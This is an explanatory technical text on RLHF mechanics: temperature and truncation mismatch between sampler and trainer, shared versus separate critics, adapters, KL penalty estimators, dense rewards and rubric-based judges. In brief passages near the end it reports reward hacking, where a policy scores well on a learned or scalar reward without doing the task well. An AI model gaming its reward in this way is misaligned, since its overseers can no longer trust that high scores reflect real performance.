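Ziegler and colleagues avoided this by building the temperature into the policy. They divided the starting model's logits by T (0.7 for the style tasks), then sampled and trained at temperature 1. Hugging Face's reproduction divides the logits by the temperature whenever it computes log-probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the KL divergence from the reference model rose faster than expected and performance got worse, though the write-up gives no figures.

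Truncation creates a larger problem, because the sampler can never draw some of the tokens to which the trainer gives a probability. With top-p sampling at 0.9 and a constant reward of 1, the average gradients on the three logits are +0.072, +0.027 and −0.099. The last is for "late", which the sampler never draws, so every draw lowers its logit.

Multiplying each update by an importance ratio does not fix this. The ratio is 0.659 / 0.731 for "sorry" and 0.242 / 0.269 for "afraid", both about 0.90. Every kept token has the same ratio, so the correction shrinks the unwanted push by about 10% without changing its direction. Exact ratios do correct a temperature mismatch, because the sampler can still draw every token.

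*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a solution called Keep Sampling Mask. The sampler records which tokens remained after truncation at each position, and the trainer applies the same mask before computing the log-probability. *Stale but Stable* (2026) expresses the mask as setting each excluded token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. In the example, the trainer's softmax then covers only the logits 2.0 and 1.0 and returns 0.731 and 0.269, the probabilities the sampler used.

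DeepSeek wanted to keep truncation because it stops extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. The company reports that using top-p sampling and the mask together preserved language consistency during reinforcement learning, but it gives no measurements of the mask's effect. Its training combined automatic rewards for reasoning and agent tasks with a reward model for general tasks.

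In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model for ten more steps on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, sampling with top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 78.7% to 75.3% without a correction. It rose to 84.2% when the trainer renormalised its probabilities over the kept tokens, almost the same as with no truncation (84.0%).

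These figures are averages over four runs. Part of the gain may be recovery from the 20 steps the starting model had already trained without the correction. In separate tests on a 2-billion-parameter model, importance ratios removed only 2% of the unwanted drift in entropy, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. The kept tokens held 99% of the probability on average, so the ratios were close to 1.

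Wang and colleagues recalculated the sampler's mask from the trainer's logits instead of saving it. A saved mask always contains the sampled token, but small numerical differences left about 0.06% of the sampled tokens outside the recalculated mask, so the researchers had to add those tokens back.

The correction has spread since DeepSeek described it. Wang and colleagues list Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 and Cognition's SWE-1.7 as systems that reuse the sampling mask. They also read the code of 19 trainers and found that four corrected for truncation automatically (one only for top-p), three offered a correction that was off by default, one would not run with truncation, and 11 had no correction. Most of the 19 sample at temperature 1 without truncation by default, so they need no correction unless a user changes the settings. One exception is ROLL, which samples at temperature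 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and corrects for neither temperature nor truncation.

Of 55 published training recipes that disclosed their sampling settings, 46 avoided the problem by sampling from the full distribution at a matching temperature, and seven trained with an uncorrected mismatch. Another 50 recipes, including most reports on large models, did not disclose their settings, so these counts are weak evidence of what the biggest developers do.

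Switching truncation off during training is simpler, and *Stale but Stable* did this in its own experiments. The 2019 code also sampled from the full vocabulary. An alternative is to make truncation part of the policy. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) did this by keeping a lagged copy of the policy and allowing only the copy's top-p tokens as actions.

A trainer that applies the mask trains the truncated policy. The excluded tokens receive no direct gradient at that position, so a user who later samples without truncation may get tokens whose probabilities training never adjusted in that context. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampler Replay* that the sampler is the policy that matters because it is the one people use. They say the trainer should copy the sampler's mask, along with its logits and hidden states.

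### A policy that starts with most of its choices made

The policies for Atari and the simulated robots learned their behaviour from scratch. A randomly initialised language model would give each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens a probability of about 0.00002, and any particular 24-token continuation a probability of about 10⁻¹¹³. It would produce only gibberish, so people would have no good reason to prefer one sample to another. Ziegler and colleagues instead started from the pretrained GPT-2, which already wrote fluent text.

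A policy was trained on 5,000 human comparisons. In each one, a person chose the best of four continuations. People preferred the trained policy's text to the starting model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Christiano and colleagues had used about as many comparisons for a single Atari game. The tasks differ too much for the two counts to be strictly comparable, but the language policy only had to learn a style, whereas the Atari policy had to learn how to play.

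Pretraining also concentrates the probabilities on a few tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues measured this in *Back to Basics* (2024), using a Llama model trained on examples of good responses but not yet with reinforcement learning. After the first token of a response, the most probable token held about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 held more than 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The first token was much less predictable. They conclude that most of the vocabulary has little chance of being chosen, and that RLHF therefore needs less protection against noisy gradients than training from scratch does.

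Newer measurements on mathematics problems also show strong concentration. In the 9-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained, a single token held more than 95% of the probability at 60% of positions, so top-p sampling at 0.95 left only one possible token there. The 60% is a share of positions and the figure for Llama is an average probability, so the two do not show a trend.

Before training, their 2-billion-parameter model had an average entropy of about 0.30 per token, which is equivalent to choosing among about 1.35 equally likely tokens. The Pong policy in the earlier example had an entropy of 0.90 with only three actions, and a uniform choice among 50,257 tokens would have an entropy of 10.8.

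Small uncertainties add up over a long response. With an average log-probability of −0.30 per token, a typical 1,000-token response has a total log-probability of about −300, or a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. A standard 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent a value that small, so a program that multiplied the token probabilities directly would get zero.

Concentration also limits what the policy can learn, because training can reward only responses that the sampler draws. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million sampled responses. If a useful opening had a one-in-a-million probability on every prompt throughout training, it would appear about twice.

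## Sharing or separating the policy, the critic and the other networks

The policy and the critic can share a pretrained trunk, each with its own head. This takes far less memory than two separate networks, but the critic's errors then change weights that the policy also uses. OpenAI shared the trunk in 2019 and separated the networks a year later. Many recent systems have no critic.

### What a critic predicts at each token

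A critic for a language model is a transformer with a different last layer. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the output matrix, which computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that outputs a single number. In the GPT-2 model described earlier, that layer would need about 1,280 weights instead of 64 million:

V(s) = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The critic computes V, its prediction of the reward still to come, at every position in the response.

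With a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal prediction is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trigonometry problem, in which the policy's chance of success fell by 0.99 when it wrongly wrote that x = 0 was the only solution. With a reward model, the ideal prediction is the average score of all the ways the policy might finish the response. In the reply to the professor, this average might be 0.5 after "Dear Professor," and 1.2 after "I am sorry".

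The critic is usually trained on finished responses, with a loss equal to the squared difference between each prediction and the reward the response received. Every position in a response has the same target, so the critic needs many responses to learn which positions are promising. If three in ten responses that pass through similar points are correct, the loss is lowest when the critic predicts 0.3 there. The policy update then uses the gap between outcome and prediction to score each token.

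### How the critic's loss can damage a shared trunk

Both heads of a shared trunk read the same hidden state, so a change that improves the critic's prediction also moves the policy's logits.

In the earlier example, "sorry", "afraid" and "late" have logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Suppose the policy and critic share a hidden state of only two numbers, 2 and 1. The first is the logit for "sorry", the second is the logit for "afraid", and 0.05 times the first is the logit for "late". The critic's prediction is half the first number minus half the second, which is 0.5, but the response scores 1.5. To raise the prediction, gradient descent increases the first number and reduces the second. With a step size of 0.1, they become 2.1 and 0.9, and the prediction rises to 0.6. The probability of "sorry" also rises from 0.659 to 0.696, and that of "afraid" falls from 0.242 to 0.210, although the critic's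 loss does not compare the two words.

In practice, the update changes the trunk's weights rather than the hidden state, so it also changes the logits on many other prompts. The damage is probably worst early in training, because a new value head starts with arbitrary weights and makes large errors. This matters less for an Atari agent, whose trunk also starts with arbitrary weights, than for a language model, whose trunk contains everything it learned in pretraining.

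There are four main ways to arrange the policy and the critic:

| Layout | Trunks to train | What the critic's loss changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk with two heads | 1 | The trunk and the value head | The critic's errors disturb the policy |
| Shared trunk with critic gradients blocked | 1 | The value head only | The critic can use only what the trunk computes for the policy |
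| Separate critic | 2 | The critic's own trunk and head | More memory and computation |
| No critic | 1 | Nothing | The algorithm needs another baseline, such as the average score of several responses |

### Why OpenAI separated the critic

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used a shared trunk for the policy and the critic. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave the critic its own transformer because they found that critic updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Their policies summarised Reddit posts and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters, and the critic and the reward model were the same size as the policy.

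In a direct comparison on summarization, separate networks scored clearly higher reward than a shared one but used more memory. The reward came from a model of human preferences, so the result applies directly to RLHF. However, people might not have preferred the higher-scoring summaries, since the comparison measured only the reward model's score.

A separate critic can also start from the reward model's weights, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' main experiments. They do not say whether the separate critic in the comparison started this way. If it did, part of the gain may have come from a better starting point rather than from protecting the policy.

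InstructGPT's critic also started from the reward model. In preliminary tests on other instruction-following models, PPO reached much higher reward-model scores with this starting point than when the critic started from the model trained on demonstrations.

Separation also lets the critic differ in size from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a critic with 6 billion parameters for every InstructGPT policy, though the policies ranged from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could sometimes predict preferences better, but its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic. Using it would also have greatly increased the compute that PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models led to equally strong policies.

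### Newer tests of shared trunks

Newer comparisons have used rewards from simulators or automatic checks instead of reward models, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, compared three layouts on simulated robots. They trained small transformers from scratch with TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs one action per state instead of a probability distribution. Each layout had three runs. Separate trunks trained stably, and so did a shared trunk that only the policy's gradients could change. When both losses changed the shared trunk, performance collapsed, and on one task the gradients grew to extreme sizes. (The paper's written list swaps the labels of the two shared layouts, but its diagrams and graphs make clear which one failed.)

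The collapse shows that sharing can fail even when there is no pretrained knowledge to destroy, but it may overstate the risk for language models. A TD3 critic learns partly from its own predictions about the next state, so its errors can compound, whereas a language-model critic can learn directly from the final reward.

A fully shared trunk can work if the critic trains first. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained language models to answer questions using search and Python, and rewarded correct answers. The policy and the critic shared a trunk that both losses could change. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the critic alone for about 2,000 steps on 32,000 recorded attempts. In this phase, they set the trunk's learning rate to a tenth of the value head's to preserve what the policy had learned.

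Without this warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two facts. Kumar and colleagues attribute the drop to early critic gradients, which corrupt the trunk and leave the policy to unlearn the damage. But the critic's predictions also missed the true success rates by an average of 0.24 without the warm-up, compared with 0.04 after it. Bad predictions would harm the policy update even if the trunks were separate, so the 9-point drop can't be attributed to trunk damage alone.

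For the larger model, the warm-up took about 420 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 400 or so for the reinforcement learning that followed. Generating the recorded attempts took most of the warm-up's GPU-hours, and fitting the critic took about 110.

Blocking the critic's gradients from the shared trunk avoids the interference without a second trunk. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ADAPT*, a model that steers a simulated robot through dark factories using sound and depth measurements. Their critic takes the hidden state as input, but its loss changes only a small value head. A second copy of the trunk would have needed a lot of extra computing resources, and they expected the critic's gradients to harm a fully shared trunk while the critic was still learning the scale of the rewards.

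Their design also shows the drawback of blocking. The robot has at most 100 steps, so the same position is worth less near the end of an episode than at the start. The policy does not receive the number of steps left, and the critic cannot change the trunk to track it. Huang and colleagues therefore feed the share of steps remaining directly to the value head. They do not report comparing this design with the other layouts, so the robot's success does not show how much the blocking helped.

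### How large a critic needs to be

A separate critic can be much smaller than the policy. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used rewards from the environment to train language models on tasks with many turns, including household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and purchases in a simulated online shop (WebShop). They built the critic from the first two of the initial policy's 28 transformer layers.

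The two-layer critic led to higher success rates than a 28-layer one on both tasks. It also cut the median time spent running and training the critic from 152 to 20 seconds per step on ALFWorld and from 92 to 8 seconds on WebShop. The critic's share of each training step fell from more than a quarter to about 4%.

This critic makes two kinds of prediction. One head predicts the return before each turn, and the other predicts it before each token. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to produce the two predictions, using a policy with 1.5 billion parameters:

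| Critic design | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate critics | 89.3% | 58.4% |
| One critic with one head | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| One critic with two heads | 93.6% | 72.8% |

Sharing a trunk helped here, but the two heads share it with each other, not with the policy. Both heads predict future reward, so they need similar information. The WebShop gaps are more convincing than the ALFWorld ones. The two-headed design averaged 91.9% on ALFWorld in the main results, so its 2.2-point lead over a single head could easily be noise.

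Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they compared one and two heads inside the TPPO critic. Their critic adds up its outputs along the response. The first output sets the starting prediction, and each later output adjusts it. Training was less stable when the first output and the adjustments had separate heads, and runs differed in how they divided the prediction between the two heads.

The conflict may arise because each VETTA head has its own target, whereas the TPPO loss depends only on the sum of its heads' outputs. If one TPPO head's output rises and the other's falls by the same amount, the prediction stays the same, so the loss does little to determine how the heads divide it.

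### One base model with several adapters

The policy, reference model, reward model and critic can all share one large base model without sharing every update. They often start from the same pretrained model, and low-rank adapters store only the differences between them. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is 1,280 by 1,280, it has about 1.6 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 1,280 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,280, so together they have 40,960 weights.

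Suppose all four networks are versions of the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and each adapter set covers the four attention matrices in all 36 layers. At 40,960 adapter weights per matrix, one set has 40,960 × 4 × 36 weights, or about 5.9 million. The reference model is the base with every adapter switched off. The policy, the reward model and the critic each have their own set, and the reward model and the critic each also have a small output head.

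| Numbers in memory (millions) | Four full networks | One base, three adapter sets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3,096 | 792 |
| Gradients and optimiser values | 4,644 | 35 |
| Total | 7,740 | 827 |

The second row assumes the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each trained weight in addition to its gradient. Only the policy and the critic train during reinforcement learning, so the full networks have 1,548 million trained weights and the adapter version has about 12 million. At four bytes per number, the totals are 31 gigabytes for the full networks and 3.3 gigabytes for the adapter version. Neither total includes the memory for intermediate results stored to compute gradients, which adapters reduce much less.

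Adapters also prevent the interference described above. The critic's loss updates only the critic's adapters and head, so it can change the hidden states the critic uses without affecting the policy's logits. With a shared trunk and blocked gradients, the critic's loss cannot change the hidden states. To initialize the critic from the reward model, the program copies the reward model's adapters and head.

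Sharing a base model between adapter sets mainly saves memory rather than computation. Each adapter set changes the hidden states from the first layer onwards, so the base model still has to run once for each network. Hydra-RLHF, a 2023 design, removes one of these runs. It trains the base model on both demonstrations and comparisons, and gives it one head for tokens and another for the reward. With the adapters off, a single run produces both the reference model's probabilities and the reward score.

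### Whether a critic is worth its cost

A critic should reduce the noise in policy updates by giving each token a baseline suited to its context. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses as the baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained policy already has less noisy gradients than one trained from scratch, which is part of the case against using a critic with preference rewards.

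Evidence also suggests that ordinary critics are poor at evaluating individual steps. Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. They stopped responses at nine points, sampled up to 128 continuations from the policy at each point, and used the share of correct answers to estimate the true value. They then checked whether the critic correctly predicted a rise or fall between neighbouring points. A standard PPO critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, which is no better than chance. In the trigonometry example, the critic predicted a rise of 0.04 when the chance of success fell by 0.99.

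Others have argued that critics are useful but fail when they are trained badly. The VC-PPO paper (2025) traced part of PPO's trouble with long reasoning to starting the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so its outputs partway through a long one can be badly biased. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic on responses from a fixed policy before the policy starts to change, much like the warm-up that Kumar and colleagues used. VAPO (2025) built on this method and reported better results in competition mathematics than leading methods without a critic.

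TPPO changes the critic's output instead. An ordinary critic makes a fresh prediction at every token, while the TPPO critic computes a running total:

V(s_t) = σ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_t).

Here c₁ is the log-odds of success given only the prompt, and each later c is the change in log-odds from one more token. The form comes from Bayes' rule. If the chance of success is 0.5, and the next token is three times as likely in responses that go on to succeed as in those that fail, the odds of success become 3 to 1, so the new value is 0.75. The critic still learns only from final outcomes, and nothing guarantees that its outputs match the true changes.

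Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models with each method, using eight responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Critic | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 35.4% | 38.5% |
| PPO | Standard | 34.6% | 37.5% |
| VAPO | Standard, with a different training recipe | 32.0% | 37.6% |
| TPPO | Running total | 41.6% | 45.9% |

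An ordinary critic gave no advantage over GRPO, and VAPO's reported lead did not appear at this scale. TPPO beat GRPO by 6.2 points on the smaller model and 7.4 points on the larger one. TPPO also worked with a single response per prompt, where GRPO has no group to average. In that setting, the larger model scored 44.9% with TPPO and 37.4% with PPO.

Why TPPO works so well is less clear. In a test that held the policy fixed, its critic predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, only 2 points more than an ordinary critic with the same loss. Part of the improvement came from the loss, since an ordinary critic trained with it also beat standard PPO, though by less. The method also assumes the reward is either 0 or 1. A reward model's scores can take any value, so TPPO would need changes before it could be used for RLHF.

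VETTA's critic takes only 4% of training time, which weakens the argument that critics need too much computation. VETTA's advantage over the best method without a critic depended on the model and the task. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, VETTA succeeded on 73.8% of WebShop tasks, while GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts, succeeded on 67.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 76.0% and 75.2%. Chen and colleagues took the GiGPO results from its developers' report, where the 75.2% figure has a margin of 3.8 points.

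## How a preference score becomes a reward for each token

A reward model gives one score to a whole response, but the policy update uses a reward for every token. Training code rescales the score, overrides it for malformed responses, and adds it to the last token's reward. It also subtracts a KL penalty from every token's reward. Many recent open models are trained with a language model's written judgment instead of a reward model's score, and some are trained without the KL penalty.

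### From the last hidden state to a score

Like a critic, a scalar reward model has a transformer trunk and a head that outputs a single number. Ziegler and colleagues initialized the trunk from the pretrained language model, since judging text requires understanding it, and gave the head random weights. Each comparison had four options, so the loss used a softmax over four scores, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options.

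The head computes a number at every position. In the style tasks, each input had 64 prompt tokens and 24 response tokens, so the head produced 88 numbers. According to Hugging Face, the 2019 code kept only the last one. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so only the last one can reflect the whole response. OpenAI's later summarisation code, which allows responses of different lengths, takes the score at the token just before the end-of-text token. A program that took the score from a padding token would get a number that had not been trained on comparisons.

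### Putting scores on a known scale

Two reward models can rank responses identically but score them on different scales. In some of their 2019 experiments, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random head, so the scale could change with each version. They therefore normalised each version so that responses from the reference model had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1.

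The code does this with a gain and a bias:

score = gain × raw score + bias, where gain = 1/σ and bias = −μ/σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores on the reference model's responses. If μ is 3 and σ is 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 5, which is one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 1.

Normalisation also keeps the KL penalty's weight stable relative to the score when the reward model changes, as it did for the entropy bonus in the 2017 experiments.

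The code rescales again during policy training. In each minibatch, it divides each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation and leaves the mean unchanged. The rewards already include the KL penalty, so this step scales differences in the score and the penalty by the same factor.

### Fixed scores for malformed responses

The style tasks required a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, where the code could cut the text. A continuation without one received a score of −1, regardless of the reward model's output.

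A continuation without the full stop scores −1, which is one standard deviation below the reference model's average on the normalised scale. A continuation that would have scored −2 therefore scores higher without the full stop. Once training has raised the average score to 2, leaving it out lowers the score by 3 points on average.

Replacing the score is safer than adding a separate reward for correct form. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) explains why with a reward that adds a language-model judge's score to the result of an automatic check. Suppose an output fails the check completely, but the judge gives it 0.4 for effort. If the judge's score has a weight of 0.5, the output earns 0.2. If the other responses in its group average less than that, training makes the failed output more likely. To prevent this, the paper sets the judge's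 score to zero whenever the check fails.

When the judge returns no valid score, *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for creative and other open-ended writing, assigns a reward of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. This raises the reward for a response that would have scored 0.3 and lowers it for one that would have scored 0.8.

### Charging the KL penalty token by token

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on

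R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the original model's. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" uses the KL penalty for three purposes. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy near text that the reward model can judge. It also preserves coherence in the paper's style tasks, where labelers judged only style.

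The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty splits into one charge per token:

reward at token t = −β [log π(y_t|s_t) − log π_ref(y_t|s_t)],

where s_t is the prompt and everything written before token t. The last token also receives the score r(x, y). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement.

In Hugging Face's example, the prompt is "usually" and the response is ", he would". Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every penalty is zero. The table shows the rewards after one update, with a score of 0.4 and β set to 0.15, the starting value for the style tasks.

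| Token | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Difference | Penalty term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | +0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | +0.006 | 0 | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | +0.6351 | −0.095 | 0.4 | 0.305 |

The update made "would" 1.9 times as likely as it was under the reference model, so it pays a penalty. The comma became less likely, so the policy earns a small bonus for choosing it anyway. (Hugging Face prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward the policy for drifting. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it, as here.)

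With a discount factor of 1, the three tokens' returns are 0.361, 0.311 and 0.305. The score therefore counts in full for the comma as well as for "would". The penalty on "would" also counts against the two earlier tokens, which is appropriate because they led to it.

### Choosing and adjusting β

With the same β, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes got quite different KL divergences from runs that differed only in their random seed, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

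e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 6, as in the style tasks, and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller limits to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 batches.

That is too slow to stop a sudden jump. Hugging Face found that PyTorch's Adam optimiser took larger early steps than the TensorFlow version OpenAI had used, because the two apply a small stabilising constant differently. Early in training, an estimate of how far the policy had moved was about six times as large with PyTorch's version. In one sentiment run with a larger GPT-2 model, the divergence from the reference model reached 17.5.

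A fixed β also needs tuning. In OpenAI's 2022 tests for InstructGPT, β values of 0 and 2 both did badly, and values of about 0.01 to 0.02 did best. These values are not directly comparable with the 0.15 used in 2019, because InstructGPT's developers shifted the reward model's scores without fixing their spread. InstructGPT's responses could also be much longer than 24 tokens, so more token penalties added up.

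### Putting the penalty in the reward or in the loss

The penalty can also go directly into the training loss. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO does this, while RLOO and REINFORCE++, which also have no critic, put it in the reward. The choice matters because training estimates the divergence using sampled tokens, and differentiating an estimate that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient.

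Let d be the difference in log-probability from the table, log π − log π_ref. The three common estimators are

k1 = d, k2 = d²/2 and k3 = e^(−d) − 1 + d.

| Token | d | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.332 | −0.332 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| he | −0.043 | −0.043 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| would | 0.635 | 0.635 | 0.202 | 0.165 |

If the current policy generated the tokens, k1 and k3 average to the true divergence, while k2 does not. Only k1 can be negative, and k3 usually varies less than k1 from sample to sample.

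To reduce the divergence, an update should lower each sampled token's log-probability in proportion to d, or raise it if d is negative. Using k1 in the reward does this. If k1 is used in the loss instead, its gradient is just the gradient of the token's log-probability, whatever the value of d. Every token is then treated as if it had received a constant reward of −β, and the effects of a constant reward cancel out on average, so the penalty adds noise to the updates without reducing the divergence.

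With k3 in the loss, the push is proportional to 1 − e^(−d) instead of d. For "would", that is 0.47 instead of 0.64, a modest error. But if the policy makes a token 100 times less likely than the reference model does, the push is 99 upwards instead of 4.6. If it makes the token 100 times more likely, the push is 0.99 downwards instead of 4.6. *DeepSeek-V3.2* links the large upward pushes to noisy updates and unstable training. To fix this, DeepSeek multiplies k3 by the importance ratio before differentiating. Because the ratio has its own derivative, the push is then exactly d when the current policy generated the tokens.

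Using k2 in the loss also gives a push of d. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore describes an estimator that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. But any penalty in the loss corrects only the token it falls on. The gradient for a whole response requires each penalty to count against the earlier tokens too, as it does when the penalty is in the reward.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four arrangements on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on math problems with verifiable rewards, so the results are indirect evidence about RLHF.

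| Arrangement | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | No | Stable |

k3 probably fails in the reward because its formula gives a positive penalty even for a token that the policy already chooses less often than the reference model does, such as the comma in the example. The penalty can then push the token's probability even further below the reference model's, which makes the penalty larger.

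Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward led to better models. With β at 0.05, it improved the Qwen model's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, relative to k3 in the loss. The gains for the Llama model were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues also found that both arrangements could stabilise training when the sampler used an outdated copy of the policy, in runs that were unstable without a penalty.

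### One score at the end or many along the way

The KL penalty varies from token to token, but the whole reply gets a single score. If a reply to the professor contains a good apology and a false excuse, that score counts equally towards the return of every token in both.

In 2023, Wu, Hu and colleagues proposed a more detailed scheme called fine-grained RLHF. Labelers marked errors inside long answers to questions, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each of three categories of error. One model scored parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. The policy received each score, multiplied by a chosen weight, at the end of the passage being scored.

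Suppose the three sentences of a reply receive rewards of +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3 for factual accuracy. Ignoring the KL penalty, the returns from the start of each sentence are 0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the false sentence has the lowest return. A single final score of 0.3 would give all three the same return. Scoring each sentence requires more detailed labelling, and someone has to choose a set of weights.

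Some later methods get token-level rewards without extra labels. Attention Based Credit, a 2024 method, divides the final score among the tokens according to the reward model's attention to each. The total stays the same, so the method changes when the policy receives the reward rather than what counts as a good response. But attention shows only which tokens affected the hidden state, not whether they made the response better or worse.

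*Grad2Reward* (2026) derives dense rewards from a language-model judge that would otherwise give one score per response. It reports better results on open-ended tasks than training with a single score. It also claims to be the first dense-reward framework for open-ended tasks, although fine-grained RLHF had already used dense rewards for long-form answers.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes CAPO, a compromise for reasoning tasks. CAPO gives every token the reward for the final answer, then subtracts a penalty from tokens in steps that a language model identifies as wrong.

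Dense rewards also give the policy more scores to exploit. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains why DeepSeek abandoned step-by-step reward models while developing its R1 reasoning model. The developers found it hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned reward for each step would inevitably lead to reward hacking, in which a policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

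### Reward models that write a judgment

A generative reward model writes text instead of computing a score with a scalar head. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the model critiques two responses and then gives a verdict. Training usually checks only the verdict. Because there are only two options, a model can reach the right verdict half the time even if its critique is worthless, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

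Developers increasingly have the judge apply a rubric, a list of criteria. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes a shift from fixed rubrics to ones that a model generates for each prompt. It trains its judge on both the rubric and the judgment for each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge with reinforcement learning before using it. Several stronger models score the same responses, and the judge is rewarded for matching their median score on each criterion and for producing valid output, but its written reasoning is not checked.

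Code then has to turn the judgments into a number. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) gives a standard formula, the weighted average

r = Σ w_k z_k / Σ w_k,

where z_k is the response's score on criterion k, from 0 to 1, and w_k is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for the reply to the professor gives a weight of 3 to apologising, 2 to proposing a new deadline and 1 to brevity. A reply that scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on these earns 4/6, or 0.67. The policy receives this number at the end of the response, just as it would receive a scalar reward model's score.

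A judge can also compare responses with one another, and the reward can then be the share of comparisons a response wins. In *MatrixReward* (2026), rewards built from comparisons on each criterion led to an average of 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 57.9 when the same method scored each response separately. But comparing every pair takes more judgments, since eight responses make 28 pairs, and it provides no absolute standard, so the best of eight bad responses still wins all its comparisons.

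### What recent open models use

Four reports show how the sources of preference rewards have changed: *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025), *DeepSeek-V3.2*, *GLM-5* (the Chinese company Z.ai, 2026), and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Report | Source of preference rewards | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | A language-model judge that scores chat responses from 0 to 1 | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | A generative reward model with rubrics | In the loss, with a strength that varies by subject |
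| *GLM-5* | Rules, a scalar reward model and a generative one | None in the reasoning stage |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The policy itself, acting as a judge with rubrics | Training settings close to those of earlier DeepSeek models |

*GLM-5* explains why its developers combined three kinds of reward. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can check. Scalar reward models are efficient and give steady scores, but a policy can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more.

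DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for V4. The policy network both writes and judges responses, and reinforcement learning trains the two skills together. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, a policy that misses an error while writing may also miss it while judging.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also lists Kimi K2 and Qwen3 among the models whose developers use rubric-like criteria, but notes that companies often document these practices only partially.

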